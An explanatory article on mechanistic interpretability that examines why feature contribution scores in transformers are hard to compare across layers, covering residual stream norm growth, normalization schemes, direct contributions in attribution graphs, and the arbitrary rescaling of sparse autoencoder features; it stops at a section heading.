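# Comparing feature contribution scores across the layers of a transformer

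## What is a feature's contribution, and why do raw scores mislead across layers?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its output, in terms of parts that a person can understand. For large language models, researchers now most often use features, which are units that activate when something recognisable appears in the text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a feature near the input of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The word fragments that activated it most strongly included *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, so it looks like a feature for European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

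A contribution score measures how much a feature matters on a given prompt, for example, how far the surname feature raised a later feature or the probability of the next word. Comparing the scores of two features is fairly safe within a layer but not across layers, such as between layer 3 and layer 20. The problem arises from the way a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) combines its layers' outputs.

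### The residual stream and its normalization

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 entries. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each token position. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which carries information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which works on each position separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes the sublayers as reading from it and writing to it.

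In the form that *Beyond Importance* (2026) gives for GPT-2 small and for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer open model, layer $\ell$ does the following to the stream $r_\ell$:

$$r'_\ell = r_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(N(r_\ell)), \qquad r_{\ell+1} = r'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(N(r'_\ell))$$

So the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the output of every sublayer so far. A vector that layer 3 wrote is still there, as a term in the sum, when layer 20 reads. (Layer 20 may not be able to make much of it by then, but it is there.)

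The $N$ in the formula is a normalization layer, which rescales the stream to a standard size before a sublayer reads it. The two common kinds are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries. GPT-2 small uses LayerNorm, while Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 2 use RMSNorm (for Llama 2, see Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In both cases the divisor, called the normalization denominator, equals the length of the stream (after centring, for LayerNorm) divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. Doubling the whole stream therefore leaves the sublayer's input unchanged, and the contribution a sublayer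 receives from a given write depends on how large the rest of the stream has become.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one number per vocabulary token, called its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each token's column in that matrix can serve as its logit direction. The more the final stream points along that direction, the higher the token's logit.

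### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

The neurons inside the MLPs would be the obvious candidates for features, but a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to find better units. The simplest is the sparse autoencoder, which takes a vector $x$ from the model and reconstructs it out of a few active features:

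$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each feature has one row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, its encoder vector $e$, and one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, its decoder vector $d$. The dot product of $e$ with the input, plus a bias, is the feature's pre-activation. The ReLU replaces negative pre-activations with zero, and the result is the activation, which measures how strongly the feature is on at that token. The activation times the decoder vector is the feature's write, and the length of that vector is the write norm. Training favours accurate reconstruction and penalises large activations, so most features stay at zero most of the time. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features per entry of the stream vector, or 24,576 per layer in GPT-2 small.

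A transcoder uses the same two formulas as an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. This makes contributions easier to trace. If one autoencoder feature sits before an MLP and another sits after it, the earlier feature affects the later one through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection changes with every prompt. A transcoder feature reads from the MLP's input and writes to its output, so the remaining connection between two transcoder features is close to linear.

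Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's version of the method, went a step further with the cross-layer transcoder. A feature there reads the stream at one layer but helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A cross-layer transcoder feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so the question "how long is its decoder vector?" has several possible answers. One paper's largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token.

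### The direct contribution

Take a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, at the same token. The pre-activation of the target is

$$h_t = e_t \cdot N(r) + b_t$$

where $r$ is the stream that the target's layer reads. Now treat the normalization denominator as a constant, $n_t$, with the value it has on this prompt. Researchers call this freezing the normalization, and they do it because division by a fixed number keeps everything linear. The learned weights and the centring are linear too, so they can go into $e_t$, and LayerNorm's learned shift can go into $b_t$. That leaves $h_t = (e_t \cdot r)/n_t + b_t$.

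The stream $r$ is a sum, so the dot product splits into one term per earlier sublayer. Each MLP's output is, to a good approximation, the transcoder's output, which is itself a sum of writes, one per active feature. The term that belongs to $s$ is

$$a_s \, \frac{d_s \cdot e_t}{n_t}$$

This formula multiplies the source's activation by the dot product of what the source writes and what the target reads, then divides by $n_t$, the size of the residual stream where the target reads it. Dunefsky and colleagues first derive the formula without $n_t$. They like this version because it separates the activation, which varies from prompt to prompt, from the dot product, which is fixed after training. They then add the normalization as a scaling constant estimated from the data. Once the dot product is divided by $n_t$, it is not fully independent of the prompt.

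Attention adds more routes. An attention head takes the stream at another position, multiplies it by a fixed matrix (its output-value matrix) and by an attention weight, and writes the result at the current position. The attention weight depends on the stream in a thoroughly nonlinear way. But freeze it at its value on this prompt and the head, too, is a linear map. Ameisen and colleagues gather all such routes into one matrix $J$, the frozen linear path. It is a sum over every route from the source to the target that runs only along the residual stream and through attention heads. The direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ is then

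$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; d_s^{\top} J \, e_t$$

with the denominators inside $J$. For a cross-layer transcoder, one adds up this expression over all the layers between source and target to which the source writes. When the target is a logit, the logit direction takes the place of $e_t$.

The formula has become standard. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies it with one transcoder per layer to Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that takes images as well as text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the cross-layer form, with the same parts frozen. Both papers draw the result as an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt and has direct contributions as its edges. The nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the logits and usually error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

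Error nodes are included as sources so that their direct contributions to a target, together with those of the features and embeddings, add up exactly to its pre-activation, apart from constants that do not depend on the input. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to diffusion models, collects those constants in a separate bias term. The ReLU or threshold is applied after this sum, so a feature can receive a large positive contribution and still be off.

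### Direct contribution and total effect

Another way to find out how much a feature matters is to change its activation and measure the effect. Yang and colleagues choose a new activation value, multiply the difference from the original value by the feature's decoder vector, add the result to the residual stream, and run the rest of the model. The resulting change in a target, through all paths, is the feature's total effect on that target.

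The two quantities can differ greatly. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the word "Analytics" contribute to this answer mostly by activating other features, in layer 13 and beyond, that promote an A in the right place, then "DA", then "DAG". Their direct contribution to the logit excludes any effect that passes through these other features. Somebody who ranked features by direct contribution would put the "say DAG" features near the top and might well conclude, wrongly, that "Analytics" hardly mattered.

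The graph misses some of the total effect, even when chains of direct contributions are counted. Frozen attention weights don't change when the source changes, so the graph leaves out effects that work by redirecting attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph correctly traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came right after an "Aunt".

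An effect in the same language model can be indirect in one graph and direct in another, depending on which transcoders were used to build the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing the signal to the next. With a cross-layer transcoder, the only Copenhagen features were in layer 1, and they wrote to many layers at once. The average path from embedding to logit was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

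### One early feature and one late feature

An invented example shows what goes wrong when the two features are many layers apart. Feature A is in layer 3 and feature B is in layer 20. Both are active at the same token, and each writes to the residual stream once, in its own layer. A target feature T reads the stream at that token in layer 22, and we also track one output logit. To simplify the arithmetic, the example assumes that normalization only divides the stream by its length, that no attention head lies on the direct routes, and that T's encoder vector and the logit direction both have length 100. The stream has length 250 where T reads it and 400 at the end of the model.

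| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 3 | 20 |
| Stream norm at that layer | 50 | 200 |
| Activation | 10 | 2 |
| Decoder norm | 1 | 15 |
| Write norm (activation × decoder norm) | 10 | 30 |
| Cosine of decoder vector with T's encoder vector | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cosine of decoder vector with the logit direction | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Activation and write norm can rank the same two features in opposite orders. Suppose feature A has an activation of 10 and a write norm of 10, while feature B has an activation of 2 and a write norm of 30. A contributes more by activation, but B contributes more by write norm, even though both numbers are easy to read off and look like measures of how strongly a feature acts.

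Part of the disagreement arises because activation scales are arbitrary. Doubling a feature's encoder vector and bias while halving its decoder vector doubles its activation but leaves its write, and therefore its write norm, unchanged. So A's activation of 10 and B's activation of 2 are in different units, and nothing in the language model determines how to convert between them.

Write norms are hard to compare across layers because the residual stream grows with depth. In many models its norm rises exponentially, and Ameisen and colleagues saw this in their 18-layer model too. Later layers tend to write longer vectors, but each component that reads the stream first divides it by its total length. A write norm of 30 in layer 20 is therefore not obviously more important than a write norm of 10 in layer 3.

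The two features also differ in how far they are from the output. Nearly all the model's features lie between A and the logit, and any of them may read what A writes and pass something on. Only a few layers follow B. Direct contribution to the logit therefore usually captures a larger share of a late feature's effect than of an early one's, which is also why it understated the effect of "Analytics". Changing the units can't fix this, because the score leaves out effects that pass through other features.

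### Four tests for a comparable score

To say whether a score allows a comparison between A and B, one needs to know what to ask of it. Four requirements cover most of what people seem to want:

1. The score does not change when somebody rescales a feature in a way that leaves the model's computation as it was.
2. The score has a stated unit, such as logits, or units of T's pre-activation, or a fraction of some named quantity.
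3. The scores of a complete set of parts add up to a known total. This property is called conservation.
4. The score predicts what happens when somebody changes the feature and runs the model again.

Activation fails the rescaling test, and different features' activations have no common unit. Activation is also a poor predictor of how much a feature affects the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the output changed. Activation predicted the size of the change less well than direct contribution to the logit did, and a score that follows multi-step paths predicted it better than either.

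Write norm passes the rescaling test and is measured as a length in the stream. It fails conservation because lengths add up only when the vectors all point the same way. For example, two perpendicular writes of length 3 and 4 have a sum of length 5. Write norm also doesn't depend on the target T, so a write can have a large norm but no direct effect on T if it is perpendicular to everything T reads.

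Direct contribution does better because rescaling the source doesn't change it, it has the units of the target's pre-activation, and contributions to the same target can be added. We can therefore compare A's contribution to T with B's contribution to T, but not with B's contribution to some other feature, whose encoder has its own arbitrary scale. Adding contributions also requires keeping their signs, because some sources lower the target's pre-activation, and not every method keeps them. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares several ways of scoring input tokens, including Information Flow Routes, whose scores are never negative. Such scores can show where information flowed, but not whether a given token helped or hurt the prediction.

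A score need not pass all four tests, and sometimes no score can. Suppose a target has a bias of −3 and receives a direct contribution of 2 from each of two sources. Its pre-activation is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and so its activation is also 1. Switching off either source lowers the pre-activation to −1, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the activation drops by 1. Each source therefore has a total effect of 1 on the activation when tested alone, and the two effects sum to 2, twice the original activation. Conservation holds for the contributions but fails for the intervention effects, even though both are calculated correctly. Dividing a pre-activation among its causes requires scores that add up, but choosing which feature to switch off requires scores that predict the result, whether or not they add up.

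## How fast does the residual stream grow, and does dividing by its norm correct for that?

In the example, feature A writes a vector of length 10 into a stream of length 50, and feature B writes one of length 30 into a stream of length 200. The obvious way to correct the write norm is to divide it by the length of the stream at that layer. Whether this makes the comparison fair depends on how the stream grows and on what later layers do to a write.

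### Measurements of the growth

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41 of 48. This exponential growth makes the norm almost five times as large over those 36 layers. The rate is similar on many different prompts. Most models in other families, such as OPT and Pythia, also have long stretches of exponential growth. In the smallest GPT-2 models, the percentage growth per layer increases with depth.

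The figures for newer models vary a good deal. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analysed, the norm grew 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small (a factor of 1.111 per layer), 1.5-fold in Google's Gemma-2-2B (1.077 per layer) and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base (1.326 per layer). At 1.326 per layer, a stream grows 4.4-fold in little more than five layers, so the Qwen figure must describe a short stretch of that model, and extending it to the full depth would be a mistake.

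*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the residual stream at five layers in each of three models and found that its norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. The absolute norms differed even more between models. At each of those layers, the streams of GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times as long as Llama's, so a write norm of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing which model it comes from.

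*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a roughly hundredfold rise in mean norm in Llama-3.2-1B, from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. That model has only 16 layers, so either the model's name or the layer number is wrong, and it is best not to rely on these figures.

The main exception to steady growth is the first token, whose norm rises sharply in the earliest layers of GPT-2 XL. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) also finds spikes at the first position in Gemma-3, Llama and Qwen models, and leaving that position out changes the paper's depth measurements, sometimes strongly. An average norm that includes the first token can therefore be far from the norm at any ordinary token.

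The norm varies much less at ordinary tokens. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured seven models on 40 prompts each and found that the norms cluster tightly around their mean. The relative spread shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. Dividing by one average norm per layer is probably good enough for most purposes.

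A few models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia and GPT-J, break the pattern in a different way: their norm falls over part of the depth. This is odd because a sublayer reads only the normalized stream, so it has no direct information about the stream's original norm. To reduce that norm, it has to write a vector of about the right size that partly cancels the stream. Perhaps the norm at a given layer is predictable enough for this to work.

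### Why the norm grows

Adding a write $w$ to a stream $r$ changes the squared length like this:

$$\|r+w\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + 2\,r\cdot w + \|w\|^2$$

The middle term depends on the angle between the write and the stream. It is positive if the write points partly along the stream, zero if it is perpendicular, and negative if it points partly against it.

Suppose every layer writes a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, such vectors are nearly perpendicular, and their dot products average zero. Each layer therefore adds 1 to the squared length on average, and after $L$ layers the norm is about $\sqrt{L}$. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why later layers need longer outputs to have much effect. But $\sqrt{L}$ growth doesn't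 match GPT-2 XL, where the measured norm rises by a factor of 4.9 between layers 5 and 41. Over the same layers, $\sqrt{L}$ rises by a factor of only 2.9, and its percentage growth keeps falling, to about 1.2% per layer by layer 40.

Writes that all point along the stream increase its norm more. If each has length 1, each adds 1 to the norm, so the norm grows in proportion to $L$. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, expect something close to this early in training, when the layers' outputs still point roughly in the direction of the embedding. The percentage that each write adds to the norm still falls with depth, to 2.5% at layer 40.

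To get a constant percentage, the writes have to lengthen along with the stream. If each layer's write is $c$ times as long as the stream and makes an angle $\theta$ with it, every layer multiplies the norm by

$$g = \sqrt{1 + 2c\cos\theta + c^2}$$

For a growth factor of 1.045, $c$ must be 0.045 if the write points exactly along the stream and about 0.30 if it is perpendicular. GPT-2 XL lies somewhere in between. Its sublayer outputs are too short to explain the growth if they were perpendicular to the stream, and they would produce far too much growth if they were perfectly aligned with it. (Liu and colleagues give $\sqrt{1+c^2}$ as the formula for aligned writes. That is the perpendicular case, since it leaves out the middle term.)

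Normalization removes the stream's length from a sublayer's input, so it isn't obvious how a transformer could produce writes that get longer with depth. Unless something about the stream's direction changes with depth, the later layers must have weights that turn inputs of a standard size into longer outputs.

In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights fit this account, because the heads' output-value matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. The evidence for the MLPs is only suggestive. Given random vectors of the same standard size, later MLPs produce longer outputs than earlier ones, and from layer 30 to layer 43 the outputs grow at the same rate as on real text. But random vectors activate about four times as many neurons as real text does, and the outputs are much longer than on real text. No single MLP weight matrix grows at the expected rate either, though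 the fraction of active neurons grows exponentially from about layer 5 to layer 20.

The learned weight in each normalization layer is another likely cause of the growth, since it multiplies the normalized stream before the sublayer reads it. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 trained models from nine families and found that these weights increase with depth, most clearly in front of the MLPs. Franke and colleagues suspect that the same weights cause the growth in a 0.5-billion-parameter GPT model they trained. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, often doesn't apply to normalization weights, so increasing them would lengthen later writes without incurring that penalty.

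Models seem to learn the exponential pattern during training. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) shows that in a model with freshly initialized weights, the variance of the stream's entries grows linearly with depth, so the norm grows as the square root of depth. *Peri-LN* (2025) describes the same linear growth at initialization, then exponential growth once training is under way. The reason for this change is less clear. One guess is that a sublayer can't easily erase an old write, because it has no access to the stream's norm, but it can always outweigh the old write with a larger new one.

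### Dilution

A write keeps its length for the rest of the forward pass, but it becomes a smaller and smaller part of the stream. For a write $w$ that enters at layer $\ell$ and that some component reads at layer $t$,

$$\frac{\|w\|}{\|r_t\|} = \frac{\|w\|}{\|r_\ell\|} \cdot \frac{\|r_\ell\|}{\|r_t\|}$$

The first factor on the right is the local share, which compares the write with the stream at the layer that writes it. The second factor is the dilution since then. At GPT-2 XL's rate, the norm grows by a factor of $1.045^{17} \approx 2.1$ between layers 3 and 20, so a write from layer 3 would lose about half its relative size by layer 20. The invented model in the example grows faster, at about 8.5% per layer, so A's write falls from 20% of the stream's length in layer 3 to 5% in layer 20 and 2.5% at the end.

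Every sublayer divides its input by the norm of the whole stream, so as the stream grows, an old write has a weaker direct effect on each new reader. This doesn't mean that old writes stop mattering. Later features can also affect new readers indirectly by reading an old write and passing on an amplified version.

In an experiment on GPT-2 XL, each sublayer could read only a window of the most recent layers' outputs. With a very short window, the model's loss (its average prediction error) was nearly 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. The loss fell smoothly as the window grew, and it fell fastest between 10 and 25 layers. At 4.5% growth per layer, an output that is 25 layers old has only a third of its original share of the stream, yet the model predicted much better when its sublayers could read outputs of about that age.

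The curve is hard to read more exactly than that, because part of the improvement comes from longer windows leaving fewer layers with missing input. A window of 25 layers, for example, already covers the entire input of the first 25 layers. Testing only the last 20 or so layers would avoid this problem but leave the earlier ones untested. In the same experiment on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, there was no clear point beyond which older writes stopped mattering.

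### Architectures that limit the growth

All this describes pre-norm transformers, which normalize only the input of each sublayer. In other designs, the norm varies differently across layers, and dividing by it has a different effect in each.

The original transformer was post-norm, which means that it normalized the stream itself after every addition:

$$r_{\ell+1} = N(r_\ell + f_\ell(r_\ell))$$

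*Peri-LN* reports that the variance of the stream stays roughly constant with depth in a post-norm model. Earlier writes are still diluted, because each normalization scales down everything already in the stream. A flat norm profile therefore doesn't show that early and late writes are comparable. Post-norm can also make training harder, because the gradient can grow or decay exponentially with the number of layers, according to *Transformers Get Stable*.

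Peri-norm, also called sandwich norm, normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the average size of the stream's entries then grows at most linearly with depth, and their variance at most quadratically. Pre-norm has no such bound. Gemma-2-2B uses peri-norm and had the lowest growth rate of the three models in *Intrinsic Structure*, though its rate of 7.7% per layer was still higher than GPT-2 XL's. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a learned scale follows the output normalization, so later layers can still write longer vectors.

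LayerNorm scaling, a remedy for what its inventors call the "Curse of Depth", multiplies the normalized input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. The problem is that as a pre-norm stream grows, the writes of deep layers become small relative to it, so those layers change it very little. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of the same width and different depths, and found that the deeper models had a higher variance at the last layer and made poorer use of their layers.

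We can roughly estimate the effect of this scaling on shares by assuming that each write shrinks in the same proportion as the input and that the writes are perpendicular. Layer $\ell$ then adds $1/\ell$ to the squared norm instead of 1, and after 48 layers the norm is about 2.1 instead of 6.9. The early writes are diluted less, but the write of layer 48 is only about 7% of the stream it joins, compared with about 15% without the scaling. Unless training compensates, the late layers have a smaller local share than they would without the scaling.

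Experimental results for LayerNorm scaling are mixed. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no discernible gain in the use of later layers on its three diagnostics and concluded that the scaling concentrates computation in earlier layers. But Srivastava and Kanan trained 1.3-billion-parameter models in which LayerNorm scaling beat ordinary pre-norm on average accuracy, 50.9% to 48.0%. The method may well help for some reason other than greater use of later layers.

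The normalized transformer, or nGPT, goes further and fixes the length of the stream at 1. After each sublayer, it moves the stream part of the way toward the sublayer's normalized output $\hat f$ and rescales the result:

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r + \alpha(\hat f - r)}{\|r + \alpha(\hat f - r)\|}$$

The model learns a separate $\alpha$ for each entry of the vector. Each step multiplies the stream's existing contents by $1-\alpha$ and then rescales them, so the update dilutes earlier contributions even though the norm never changes. Franke and colleagues replace the exact rescaling with fixed constants, which takes less compute and still prevents most of the norm growth.

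Figliolia and Millidge instead track the stream's length and direction separately. Their network removes the part of each write that points along the stream and multiplies the rest by the stream's current scale. The angle by which a write turns the stream therefore doesn't depend on the stream's length, and layers at all depths have a comparable effect on its direction. Standard models in the same experiments reached norms up to 120 times as large.

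Srivastava and Kanan disagree that growth needs a remedy. Their method reduces each sublayer's input and amplifies its output, which gives the stream 4 to 100 times the variance it had in the model they started from. The method matched the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute.

### Three ways to state a share

Even in an ordinary pre-norm model, "divide by the norm of the stream" is ambiguous, because the stream has a different norm at every layer. Here are the results for A and B with three different divisors:

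| Write norm divided by the stream's norm | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| At the layer that writes (local share) | 20% | 15% |
| At layer 22, where T reads | 4% | 12% |
| At the end of the model | 2.5% | 7.5% |

A scores higher on local share, but B scores three times as high as A on the other two measures. This matches the ratio of their raw write norms, because dividing both writes by the same number gives them a convenient unit without changing their ratio.

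Local share does change the comparison, but it measures only how much a feature altered the stream at the moment it wrote. That is a reasonable way to compare feature A at layer 3 with feature B at layer 20, but it doesn't account for the dilution of A's write over the 17 layers before B writes. To measure how much of a write reaches T or the output, the divisor should be the norm at that point.

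(A cross-layer transcoder feature has a separate local share in each layer it writes to. For its share at a reading layer, one first adds up all the vectors it has written by then and takes the length of the sum.)

Like the write norm itself, none of these shares has the property of conservation. The perpendicular writes of length 3 and 4, for instance, have norm shares of 60% and 80% in a stream of length 5. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, use a measure that does add up, which is the projection of the write onto the stream, divided by the stream's squared norm:

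$$\mu(w) = \frac{r \cdot w}{\|r\|^2}$$

If $r$ is the sum of the writes $w_i$ (counting the embedding and the biases as writes), then the dot products $r \cdot w_i$ add up to $r \cdot r = \|r\|^2$, so the shares $r \cdot w_i / \|r\|^2$ add up to 1. The two perpendicular writes have shares of 9/25 and 16/25, or 36% and 64%.

This projection share equals the norm share times the cosine of the angle between the write and the stream, so it can be positive or negative. If A's write has a cosine of 0.2 with the final stream and B's has a cosine of −0.1, their projection shares at the end of the model are +0.5% and −0.75%. B's share is negative because its write reduces the final stream's length along the stream's own direction.

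The shares sum to 100% because they are signed, but an individual share can be negative or far above 100%. If one layer writes a vector of length 10, a later layer cancels nine-tenths of it, and nothing else is in the stream, the shares are 1,000% and −900%. Both are correct, but they are not very useful for measuring how important either layer was.

Mickus and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, an early Google language model, on 10,000 English sentences from European Parliament proceedings. They divided the stream into four parts: the input embedding, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs, and a remainder of biases and mean corrections. The embedding dominated at first, but its share fell to 4.5% by the last layer. Attention averaged no more than 30% at any layer, while the MLPs had 40% or more at most layers. The embedding was heavily diluted even though BERT is a post-norm model,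 whose architecture doesn't let the norm grow.

The order of the sublayers affects these numbers. Each BERT layer runs attention before the MLP, so an attention output passes through one more normalization than the MLP output from the same layer. Mickus and colleagues think this partly explains why attention scores so low. They also warn that the four parts aren't independent, because the normalization denominators that rescale each part depend on the whole stream, and the MLPs compute their outputs from everything that came before. A projection share therefore attributes each output to the component that wrote it, but doesn't separate the computations that produced those outputs.

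### Relative size and actual importance in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured local shares for whole sublayers in Llama 3.1 70B, a pre-norm model, and compared them with the results of interventions. They used ten grade-school maths problems. For each sublayer, they divided the norm of its output by the norm of the residual stream just before the output was added, and they also computed the cosine between the output and that stream.

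The shares were fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. A constant exponential growth rate would not produce this pattern. The stream still grew rapidly, but the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. According to Csordás and colleagues, the likely reason is weight decay, which discourages the later layers from developing weights large enough for their outputs to grow as fast as the stream.

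The cosine changed at the same place. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half, then turned positive again in the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues read a negative cosine as a sign that a layer is erasing content from the stream, a positive one as a sign that it is strengthening existing content, and a zero cosine as a sign that it is adding something new. They admit that this is crude, because the cosine can't distinguish a layer that erases one feature and writes another from a layer that only erases.

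This pattern holds only partly in other models. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B had the same drop in the middle. In the Qwen 3 models the later layers declined less, and in Qwen 3 32B the early layers were less important than the late ones.

To test whether layers with small shares were unimportant, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and ran the rest of the model. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later layers' outputs much less than skipping one in the first half, and it had very little effect on the tokens that followed. But it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers' small local shares therefore seem to be a fair guide to their effect on later layers, but not to their large effect on the output.

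These results are for whole sublayers, and each sublayer's output is the sum of the vectors that many features write. A sublayer can have a small share because all its features write short vectors or because they write long ones that cancel, so one can't infer the share of a single layer-20 feature from the share of layer 20.

### Large writes that nothing reads

Just as a small write can matter a great deal, a large one can have no effect. LayerNorm gives an exact example. Suppose a feature adds the same number to every entry of the stream. LayerNorm's centring removes the addition before any sublayer or the unembedding matrix can read it. The feature could account for 90% of the stream's length and the model's output would be exactly the same without it. (This wouldn't hold in a model with RMSNorm.)

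In many models, a handful of entries in the stream, called massive activations, have enormous values, sometimes thousands of times the average. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* notes that they can dominate the norm while staying roughly constant across inputs. A feature that writes to those entries would have a very large share but would explain almost nothing about why the model treats two prompts differently. Removing it might still be a bad idea, since the massive activations set most of the normalization denominator and every other write would be rescaled. Massive activations also make the local shares of ordinary features look tiny.

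For most features, the effect of a write depends on how well its direction matches what later components read. At layer 22, B's write is 12% of the stream's length and A's is 4%. But A's write has a cosine of 0.5 with T's encoder vector, so it extends 5 units in the direction that T reads, while B's write, with a cosine of 0.1, extends only 3. T therefore receives more from A, but the output logit receives 12 units from B and only 1 from A. B's share of the stream's length is three times A's in both places.

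## Which differences in feature scale are arbitrary, and how can they be removed?

The comparison of A's and B's contributions to T used only the lengths and directions of their writes. It ignored their activations, 10 and 2, because a feature's activation can be rescaled by any positive factor without changing what the feature does. The scale of T, like that of every other target, is arbitrary for the same reason. Several methods remove this arbitrariness, and they can rank A and B differently.

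### The rescaling symmetry

Take a feature with encoder vector $e$, bias $b$ and decoder vector $d$. Choose any positive number $c$, multiply $e$ and $b$ by $c$, and divide $d$ by $c$. For positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so on every input $x$ the rescaled feature writes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,e\cdot x + c\,b)\,\frac{d}{c} \;=\; c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(e\cdot x + b)\,\frac{d}{c} \;=\; \mathrm{ReLU}(e\cdot x + b)\,d$$

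If a feature's encoder weights and bias are multiplied by $c > 0$ and its decoder vector is divided by $c$, its activation becomes $c$ times as large, but the vector it writes and the reconstruction stay the same. Each feature can have its own $c$, so an autoencoder with 24,576 features has 24,576 scales that its output doesn't determine. The factor can't be negative, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is not $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so it isn't arbitrary when a feature is on or in which direction it writes.

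Feature B has an activation of 2 and a decoder norm of 15. Rescaling with $c = 15$ changes its activation to 30 and its decoder norm to 1, while $c = 1/2$ changes them to 1 and 30. All three versions write the same vector of length 30 on this prompt and behave identically on every other prompt. However, A's activation of 10 is lower than B's when $c = 15$ and higher in the other two versions.

Many recent autoencoders and transcoders use a JumpReLU in place of the ReLU. It leaves the pre-activation $z$ unchanged if $z$ exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$, and otherwise outputs zero. The rescaled feature has to switch on at exactly the same inputs as before, so its threshold must become $c\theta$. Suppose B's threshold is 0.5 in its original form. In the version with $c = 15$ it has to be 7.5. If someone left it at 0.5, an input with an original pre-activation of 0.1 would now reach 1.5 and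 wrongly switch the feature on. (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, in a later Anthropic training setup, store the logarithm of each threshold, in which case one adds $\log c$.)

The symmetry fails for TopK autoencoders, which keep the $K$ highest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. Rescaling a single feature can change its rank and therefore which features are on. One can still convert a TopK feature's activation to another unit, but only after the top $K$ have been selected.

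Arbitrary scales can also affect which features researchers choose to study. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), which covers seven language models, selects the features with the highest activations on each prompt, then converts those activations into decoder contributions using each autoencoder's own convention. This selects the features with the longest writes if all the decoder vectors have the same length. Otherwise, the selection depends partly on arbitrary scales, and converting the activations afterwards can't recover features that were left out.

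### What rescaling changes and what it doesn't

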